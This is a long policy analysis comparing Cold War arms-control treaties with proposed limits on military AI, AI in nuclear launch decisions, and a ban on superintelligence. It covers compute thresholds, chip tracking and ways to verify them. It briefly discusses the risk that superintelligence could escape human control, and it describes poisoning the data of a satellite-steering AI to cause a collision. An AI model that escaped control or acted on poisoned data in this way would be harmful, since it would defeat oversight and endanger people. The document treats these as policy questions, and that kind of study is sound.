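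Suppose a company's delivery drones each carry a camera and a vision model, a program trained to recognize objects in images. The model finds the customer's doorstep and guides the drone to it. Without repeating the expensive original training, engineers could retrain the model to recognize military trucks and program the drone to dive at them. The camera, motors and chip would stay the same, and nobody could tell by looking at the drone that its software had changed. Someone would still have to load an explosive, but it could fit in the parcel compartment.

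An inspector could easily establish that the drone carries a vision model, but this would not prove a violation, because the lawful version has one too. Finding a warhead inside a satellite would prove a violation, although the warhead is very hard to detect.

Nuclear inspectors have used measurements to tell similar-looking weapons apart. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads to distinguish them. No instrument can distinguish software in this way. Researchers are trying to predict what AI models will do by studying their internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods yet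 produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

Governments could let inspectors examine the software itself. Lamberth and Scharre object that after the inspectors left, a state could install a different version far more quickly than it could build another missile. Inspectors could leave devices behind to report any change, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict might then look like a violation and alarm the other side. Engineers could also build the permitted program into a chip so nobody could alter it. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until governments solve the problem of updates.

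### Satellites that can repair or disable others

The treaties on places have the same difficulty wherever they allow equipment that can also serve as a weapon. For example, a satellite that can approach and grab another can refuel it, repair it or move it out of the way, but it can also push a working satellite off course or damage its sensors.

Several countries have this ability. In 2007 the American Orbital Express mission became the first to transfer fluid between spacecraft and capture one with a robotic arm autonomously, according to Secure World Foundation. In January 2020 a commercial spacecraft docked with a communications satellite and repositioned it, according to the foundation's *Commercial and Civil Robotic Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*. In 2022 China's SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite to a higher orbit, away from working ones.

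The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, dated July 2026, gives SJ-21 as an example of Chinese "inspection and repair" systems that could also function as weapons. The same description would fit American spacecraft that can dock with others, but the fact sheet covers only Chinese and Russian threats. Secure World Foundation reports that observers have generally not linked the American missions to weapons.

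Article IV does not mention these satellites. Even if the treaty banned every weapon from space, as some lawyers have argued, governments would still have to decide whether a repair satellite is a weapon. Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" for others, but according to *RPO Activities* (Samson 2026), each state decides for itself what that means.

A minimum distance between satellites would not solve the problem because, as Samson explains, the threat often depends less on how close a satellite is than on how much it would have to change its velocity to reach its target. She cites a group of government experts who concluded in 2024 that checking such systems might mean monitoring how states use them as well as assessing what they can do. Samson suggests that governments begin by agreeing on what counts as normal behavior, as American and Soviet negotiators did for warships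 at sea.

A software change could also make a satellite dangerous. Azcárate Ortega describes how someone could feed false data to an AI system that steers a satellite, causing it to collide with another satellite. She knows of no documented case. Like the delivery drone, the satellite would become a weapon without anyone launching new hardware.

Japan, France, India and Germany are building or planning "bodyguard" satellites to protect their spacecraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward 'Bodyguard' Satellites*. A satellite that can drive off an attacker can probably also attack. The Outer Space Treaty clearly applies to a nuclear weapon in orbit because it bans that kind of object there altogether. How it applies to a repair satellite is unclear, because orbit is full of lawful satellites and only the operator's intentions would make this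 one a weapon.

### The case for the Outer Space Treaty as a model

Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known advocate of the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI. In *Lessons from history* (2020), she argued that governments agreed on the treaty in a world at least as dangerous as today's. Its drafters kept it short and did not try to foresee every problem. She called this limited scope "a feature and not a flaw," because it gave governments a common framework before anyone landed on the Moon. She also credited political leadership, especially President Kennedy's.

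In her later book *AI Needs You*, Harding rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. She also thinks that describing AI as an arms race helps make it one, according to the BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*.

Harding's comparison is mainly about politics, so the lack of a physical boundary around AI does not refute it. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a summary of her book, she writes that she is less interested in the space race's technical details than in how rivals came to cooperate. She also concedes that the treaty's drafters did not expect space technology to become so cheap or private companies to acquire it.

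In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the lawyer Simon Chesterman (2025) quotes Harding's claim that AI, like space in the mid-twentieth century, is "a blank sheet for global norms," and calls it an exaggeration. He also finds space a curious example for someone who wants the public to have more say over AI, since Elon Musk, also a leading figure in AI, now dominates the American space program.

The history of the treaty supports Harding's point that hostile governments can agree on limits while they are competing. It gives less support to her emphasis on leadership, because neither superpower had much need for bombs in orbit. Political will may achieve less when governments want the weapon.

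Her defense of a limited treaty is also only partly right. Leaving out issues such as conventional weapons in orbit made the treaty quick to negotiate, but those gaps remain nearly sixty years later. Khan proposes creating a body that can adjust the rules as the technology changes. The Outer Space Treaty has no such body, and governments that benefited from a gap in the rules might not agree to let such a body close it.

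The comparison works better for a narrow use of AI than for AI as a whole. Companies and armed forces already have the kind of vested interests in AI that Eisenhower wanted to prevent in space, but they may have none in a particular use that nobody has deployed.

### Lamberth and Scharre on desirability and feasibility

Lamberth and Scharre doubt that governments could control military AI broadly, but think limits on some uses are possible. They say arms control has to be both desirable and feasible. Whether it is desirable depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its "perceived horribleness," which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a war. Whether it is feasible depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check on one another, and how many of them have to agree.

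They use nuclear and chemical weapons to show how a weapon's desirability affects whether governments ban it. Governments have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. Many armed forces expect AI to change warfare, so they may resist limits even on uses that frighten them.

Compliance can fail by accident. Lamberth and Scharre recount that in 1940 Britain and Germany were still holding back from bombing each other's cities when German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides abandoned their restraint. An autonomous weapon that misidentified a target could similarly break an agreement without any commander ordering the attack.

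The bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed fit this framework well. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth say that agreements on destabilizing weapons succeeded particularly when they needed few countries to take part.

Lamberth and Scharre, however, overstate how much verification the Outer Space Treaty provides. They write that states must let others observe their space launches, but observing a launch requires the launching state's consent. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has therefore lasted with weaker checks than they suppose. Governments might similarly accept an AI agreement they could not fully verify, provided a cheater would gain little.

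A technology's wide use also doesn't rule out a ban on particular weapons made with it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that governments had no trouble defining a submarine or an airplane. The early limits on these weapons failed because complying with them in war was impractical or dangerous. For example, a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship could be an easy target even for a lightly armed crew.

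Poor definitions can still ruin a ban. Governments outlawed poison gas before the First World War, but only in projectiles. At Ypres in 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters, which the wording allowed.

### A boundary based on function

Governments could ban AI from performing a particular function. One proposal in the talks on autonomous weapons, for example, would ban AI from choosing people to attack without human approval. This would outlaw the converted drone but not the delivery drone. The rule would apply to any model on any chip, so it would not go out of date as the technology improved. The ban on blinding lasers similarly sets no limit on a laser's power.

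Such a rule leaves the capability in place, which is its weakness. An army could lawfully keep thousands of drones that need human approval to attack, then remove that requirement with a software update on the first day of a war. Outsiders might not be able to prove the change even after an attack.

Functions that other states can observe are easier to regulate. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how unmanned warships behave near other vessels. Other navies could see whether a ship kept its distance or gave a warning without knowing how its software worked. Such rules would not help with AI that advises commanders at headquarters, and a software update could still change a ship's behavior overnight.

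### A boundary based on the connected system

A ban could instead keep AI out of a particular system, such as the one a government uses to order a nuclear launch. It would cover every kind of AI, so negotiators would not have to predict which models might be dangerous. But it would not cover AI outside that system that influences the same decision, such as AI that analyzes the radar data officers rely on. Rivals also could not see inside a government's command system to check whether it was complying.

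Where the system is a weapon, governments could ban the weapon whether or not it uses AI. In an example from Lamberth and Scharre, governments that feared swarms of small armed drones hunting people could prohibit all small armed drones, so that inspectors would not have to determine which ones use AI. Several Cold War treaties banned or limited whole classes of missiles for a similar reason, even though the main worry was nuclear warheads.

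This rule would cover the converted drone once someone had armed it, whatever its software. It would not cover the same vision model in a larger drone or a guided missile, or unarmed delivery drones that could be converted. Armies would also have to give up far more than under a ban on a single function, because the rule would prohibit the remotely piloted drones they already use in large numbers.

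### A boundary based on computing hardware

Chips are the part of AI most like a missile or a warhead, because they are physical objects that governments can count and track. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and only a few countries control essential steps in making those chips. The United States is one of them, and in October 2022 it used that control to restrict exports of advanced chips to China.

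Such a limit would still work if some chips were smuggled, because a state would need a great many to train a leading model. Recent proposals, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), rely partly on controlling hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties as its strongest precedents. Both have international inspectorates, which the treaties on places lack.

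A hardware limit would do little about the drone. Running a trained model usually takes much less computing power than training it, and a model that recognizes trucks does not need to be among the largest. The limit would also restrict civilian and military projects alike if they needed the same number of chips.

The limit would weaken as methods improved. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing power needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a model that needed 16,000 chips when governments set the limit could be trained in the same time with 1,000 chips three years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more civilian projects under it.

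Chip controls also cannot reverse the spread of a trained model. Open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals, and someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model online even though the company had tried to limit access. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest that governments may also need export controls on the most powerful trained models.

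## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

Of the uses of AI that governments might ban in advance, deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons most resembles the Cold War cases. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, none admits to having given this decision to a machine, and their leaders have little wish to give it up. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision. But a year later, no nuclear-armed state voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject.

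### What machines already do

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and equipment that detect attacks, advise leaders and send orders. Machines have done much of this work for decades.

Computers are most established in warning, where they turn signals from radars and satellites into alerts. Some of these alerts have been false. In 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, meant for training, appeared on live American warning screens. In September 1983 Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles.

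Armed forces use AI to search satellite images for objects, which can include missile launchers. Computers have also long helped planners match warheads to targets. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make the decisions for them. Once someone gives a launch order, it travels as a coded electronic message, so its transmission is largely automatic.

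### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union is the state known to have come closest to automating nuclear retaliation. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described its Perimeter system publicly in 1993. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives a fuller account, based largely on information from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on the system.

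In these accounts, Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff was lost, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets. As the rockets flew over the country, they would radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet officials considered a version without a crew but rejected it.

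Perimeter entered service in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that it was still on duty. Most of the detail comes from a few former insiders, and outsiders cannot confirm how much freedom the crew had to refuse to launch or how Russia has changed the system since. This evidence does not support popular descriptions of Perimeter as a machine that fires by itself, or claims that it now runs on AI.

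Yarynich thought the system made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch on an unconfirmed warning. A government might want at least some automation for the same reason, especially if it fears that an enemy will kill its leaders first.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made their commitments in 2022. The American Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain's defense ministry promised that, whatever AI it used, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times." The three governments also made a joint commitment in a paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These are national policies, which a later government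 can change.

In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to do the same, as GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reported. China joined the United States six months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made such a statement before.

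The Biden–Xi statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It contains no definition of human control, no procedure for raising doubts and no promise of further talks on nuclear command.

### The General Assembly vote of 2025

Mexico led the effort to bring the subject to the General Assembly, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as its first co-sponsors. The disarmament committee approved their draft at the end of October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from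 RSIS, a Singapore research school.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that AI in these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." Despite the word "demands," the resolution does not bind these states.

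In its resolution, the UN General Assembly noted the Biden–Xi statement and a British and French promise of "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing their leaders' decisions or carrying them out. It did not mention that the United States had joined that promise in 2022. Since the promise already covers most of what the Assembly demanded, Britain and France probably objected less to human control than to the Assembly setting rules for their nuclear forces. The *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France gave for itself, Britain and the United States, called the Non-Proliferation Treaty the foundation for achieving a world without nuclear weapons.

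A better-known American objection was to a different resolution, on military AI in general. The United States said that resolution could lead to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also said that deciding the future of AI at the United Nations would grossly violate national sovereignty (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024.

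Other governments criticized the details of the nuclear text, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but complained that the text did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically. Egypt also voted in favor but regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear powers, which rejected it anyway.

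### Washington, Beijing and Moscow in 2026

The Trump administration's vote against Resolution 80/23 did not cancel American policy on human control. In December 2024 Congress had also written into a defense law that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. But at the Security Council in September 2026, the administration's representative opposed global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organizations, according to the Russian technology outlet CNews.

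At the same meeting, China's representative called for limits on AI and close cooperation on safety. Beijing has therefore accepted the principle of human control and generally favors international rules, but it did not vote for the resolution that combined the two. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to begin in September 2026 lets them discuss the subject without the other nuclear powers.

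Russia has made no commitment comparable to the Biden–Xi statement. Its published nuclear doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. This implies human control, but the doctrine includes no promise about AI. Russia is willing to use the General Assembly for other AI questions, and in November 2026 it won a committee vote there, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions, for a resolution on developing countries' access to AI. The resolution expressly excludes military uses.

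India moved closer to a commitment in October 2026. Its delegate, Manish Tewari, told the disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans," according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### Whether a ban would cost little

The conditions that let states accept the Cold War bans without giving up much mostly hold for a ban on AI making the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. In most circumstances, a government would gain little by handing that decision to a machine, and its leaders would lose their most important power. The main possible benefit is certain retaliation after a surprise attack, but governments have other ways to get this, such as missile submarines that can survive an attack, airborne command posts, and launch authority given to human commanders in advance.

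Substitutes are weakest for a state with a small arsenal and few places to hide it. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer would launch the strike. Either way, the law suggests that North Korea would be one of the hardest states to bring into a ban. North Korea also voted against the resolution.

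Existing programs are a serious obstacle only if the ban covers more than the launch decision. Governments already depend on automated warning systems and electronic communications, and several want AI to analyze the data. The Biden–Xi statement does not restrict any of these uses, much as the Seabed Treaty did not restrict listening devices.

A complete ban would need the agreement of all nine nuclear-armed states, which is harder to get than in 1963, when only two states could put a warhead in orbit. An agreement among the United States, China and Russia would still be useful, because those three have the largest arsenals and an accidental war between any two of them would be the most destructive.

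### What human approval leaves out

A human can keep formal control of a launch decision while depending on an AI system for everything that goes into it. The system might classify a radar signal as an attack, estimate how many missiles are coming, and recommend a response. A president with only a few minutes to decide may have no practical way to question the system's conclusions. The Biden–Xi statement would permit this, because a person would still give the order.

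| Function | Current role of machines | Biden–Xi statement (2024) | British and French promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Automated for decades | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Intelligence analysis | AI helps sort images and other data | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Planning advice | Computers help prepare plans; American commanders want AI to assist | Not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
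| Transmission of orders | Largely electronic | Not covered | Covered if critical to carrying out the decision |
| Decision to launch | No state admits delegating it | Covered | Covered |

The British and French wording is better because it also covers the information a leader receives. But it requires only "human control and involvement," and someone who only briefly checks an AI system's output still counts as involved. The General Assembly's resolution mentions the danger of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgment, but sets no standard for preventing it.

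An example with invented numbers shows why human approval may add little. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a real attack is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

About 99 in 100 alarms are therefore false. Suppose a second, equally reliable sensor also reports an attack, and the two sensors fail independently. Both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so the probability that the attack is real rises to about 99 percent. But if a single AI system processes the data from both sensors, one software error could produce both alarms. An officer who treated the alarms as independent would be almost certain of an attack that probably was not happening.

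Human approval is therefore a useful safeguard only when the person has independent evidence, enough time and the freedom to refuse. Petrov had some of each. He doubted the satellite warning because it did not fit what he knew about how a war would probably start, and ground radar did not confirm the warning.

### What an outsider could check

Other governments can observe missile silos, bombers and some military exercises. They could also detect a test of a command rocket like those in Perimeter. But they could not see whether a program inside a bunker was giving advice or issuing orders. A government could remove the need for human approval without deploying anything that rivals would notice.

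Inspection is unlikely to solve this problem. Lamberth and Scharre cite an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. This is especially true of nuclear command, where an inspector who learned how orders reach the missiles would also learn how to block them. Perimeter had been in service for about eight years before Blair described it publicly, and the details came from people who knew the system, not from inspections.

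A declaration can still be useful, because a government gains little by breaking this promise. A state that secretly automated its launch decision would increase its own risk of accidental war, and a secret system would deter no one. Rivals therefore have less reason to fear cheating than they would under a limit on warheads. A public promise also gives legislators and officers grounds to object if someone proposes such a system.

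Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an agreement has had little effect on whether states keep it, and that fear of retaliation in kind matters more. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. This is only partly reassuring for nuclear command, because a government cannot retaliate for a violation it never sees. Compliance would depend mainly on each government's interest in keeping control of its own weapons.

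### From declaration to binding rule

Mexico also introduced Resolution 1884, the 1963 text on weapons in orbit, but the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on its wording beforehand. Governments without nuclear weapons wrote the 2025 text, and the governments that would have to carry it out refused to support it. The Biden–Xi statement is closer to the superpowers' declarations of intent that preceded the 1963 resolution, but Russia has not joined the statement.

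RSIS thinks Resolution 80/23 has created an important platform for further talks, and the Assembly put the subject on its agenda for 2026. India's Observer Research Foundation is more doubtful in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* because of great-power rivalry and the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The record so far supports those doubts. The resolution asked states to develop common understandings at treaty meetings, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

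The easiest next step would be for the United States, China and Russia to issue the 2024 sentence together and then invite the other nuclear powers to join. A treaty would need more precise wording. It could forbid any system from issuing or carrying out a launch order unless an authorized person had decided on that particular use of nuclear weapons after receiving the warning. This would prevent a government from setting launch conditions in advance, leaving a machine to act on them, and calling its earlier instruction a human decision.

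To make approval meaningful, the treaty could also require that the person see warning data from at least two sources that the same AI system had not processed. It could still allow AI for analysis, communications security and accident prevention. Instead of inspections, governments could publish their rules for human control, report serious false alarms to one another in confidence, and have the officers responsible for warning systems meet regularly.

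Russia would probably insist on keeping Perimeter. The treaty could allow this if a crew had to decide on each launch and could refuse, which is how Yarynich and Hoffman describe the system. Other governments would have to trust Russia that the system works this way.

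## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence before it exists

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would be far better than people at all or nearly all mental work. Some researchers and politicians want governments to ban it now, because they fear that people could not control it and that it might kill everyone. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

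In the earlier cases, governments mainly feared what a rival would do with a weapon. Supporters of this ban fear superintelligence no matter who builds it, and think a superintelligence built in America would endanger Americans as much as one built in China.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They argue that developers cannot be sure what an AI system will try to do, because they don't write its goals by hand but train it by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. Experts disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if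 AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and his colleagues think that even a 10 percent risk would justify a halt of several decades.

### Defining something that nobody has built

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." The definition in an American bill from September 2026 also covers AI that surpasses people in most fields. Inspectors could not safely use either definition as a test, because a system would have to exist before it could meet one.

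The draft gets around this by having the parties presume that a developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, then, the limits determine what is illegal. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, but they note that it does not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. They want to prevent accidental creation too, so their treaty has to cover work that only leads towards superintelligence.

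### The limits on training

The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Developers also could not use more than 10²³ operations to retrain a model that existed before the treaty.

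The upper limit is below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale without a special exemption. The draft therefore aims to prevent superintelligence before it exists by restricting a kind of training that already takes place. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. One of their precedents is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap ships they already had.

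### Chips and data centers as things to inspect

To enforce these limits, governments would track the specialized chips that developers need for training. Under the draft, anyone whose chips have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

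The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. In a low-precision number format, and at half their maximum speed, 16 such chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The time they would need to reach the upper limit is

10²⁴ / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or about two years. They would reach the lower limit in about a week. An owner of undeclared chips could therefore carry out small training runs, but would find a prohibited one very slow.

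Large data centers are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. China is developing its own supply chain, which could weaken this control.

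Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. They could measure a data center's power use, or rerun some of its declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not verify the chips' use, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Devices built into chips might allow remote checks, but secure devices could take two to five years to develop.

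These checks go much further than any in the Cold War treaties that banned weapons from particular places, but the United States or China could block a short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory. Such an inspection would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and whose first members would be those two countries. If one blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence and on whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

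### The restrictions on research

Like other hardware limits, the draft's limits on training and chips would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it would be 27 times lower after three years, and the 16 undeclared chips could do in about four weeks what would take them two years today.

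The draft would therefore ban or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They compare their rule to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it.

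This is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A small team looking for a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

### States outside the treaty

The superpowers could accept the Seabed Treaty without France and China because a few foreign missiles on the ocean floor would not have changed the strategic balance. A ban on superintelligence, however, would fail if even one outsider built it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that another country might take a couple of years to catch up if China stopped too.

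The proposals offer countries outside the treaty a reason to join. Parties could buy AI chips from one another and use them under supervision, but by default they would not sell chips to other countries. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, parties could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centers. The other parties would promise not to treat such an attack as a provocation if it was measured.

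That promise would not bind the country under attack. If Russia stayed outside the treaty, for example, an attack on its data centers could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese pressure to bring in nearly every country, so that force would rarely be needed. This is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips, but less so for a nuclear power.

### How the ban would end

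The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have had years of success in solving safety problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving.

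Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none of them sets out conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. An AI treaty needs such conditions more than most, because it would postpone large economic benefits as well as dangers.

The options Finke considers all have drawbacks. An expiry date is easy to verify, but companies could use the waiting period to prepare to resume. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not want to be bound by its opinion. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set conditions for developing AI safely. The 1899 balloon ban shows the risk of a fixed period, since it lapsed just as governments began to want aircraft.

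Finke would also let a country leave in extraordinary circumstances with only four months' notice. His example is an outsider starting to build a data center that could match those of the treaty's members. He notes that the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while the outsider caught up. But a short notice period gives the remaining members less time to respond to a country that leaves to race ahead, which is why Scher and colleagues want a year.

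### How the proposal compares with the Cold War bans

Most of the conditions that made the earlier bans easy to accept are missing for AI. Governments expected little from bombs in orbit and had missiles that did the same job better. Many governments and companies now expect enormous benefits from more capable AI, and nothing else would provide them. No company's share price depended on orbital bombs in 1963, but companies have already built data centers and hired staff to develop AI, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that their valuations depend on further breakthroughs.

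The draft exempts existing models and specialized research, which would preserve much of AI's current value. But unlike the Seabed Treaty, which exempted what the superpowers most wanted to keep, it would ban what the leading companies most want to build.

The two leading countries are also unevenly matched, with American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones by Finke's estimate. A ban would therefore require the United States to give up a lead, while China, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, is close enough to believe that it can catch up. Both may therefore expect to gain from competing. In the simple model of the Cold War bans, one country's loss was the other's gain, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would harm both. If the two governments believed this, being ahead would be worth much less to them.

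Two conditions favor a ban on superintelligence. Few countries and companies are near the frontier of AI development, and the chips they need are easier to find than a small warhead hidden in a satellite.

### The politics of 2026

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 politicians in two countries were trying to write a ban on superintelligence into national law. In Britain, more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by their colleague Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

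In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and safety rules, companies could not train or modify any model above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. Some offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The bill also calls for international agreements to prevent other countries from building superintelligence (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).

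Both versions of the bill are still in committee, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in November, which could help. He also reports that voters passed about 33 local measures restricting data centers, but mainly over electricity bills and noise.

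Some AI executives have discussed slowing down, and technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on AI on the day Sanders presented his bill, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). But the companies mostly want to control the pace of development, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ban. OpenAI, for example, has described gradually raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety methods improve.

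President Donald Trump opposes binding limits. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, he also rejected global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

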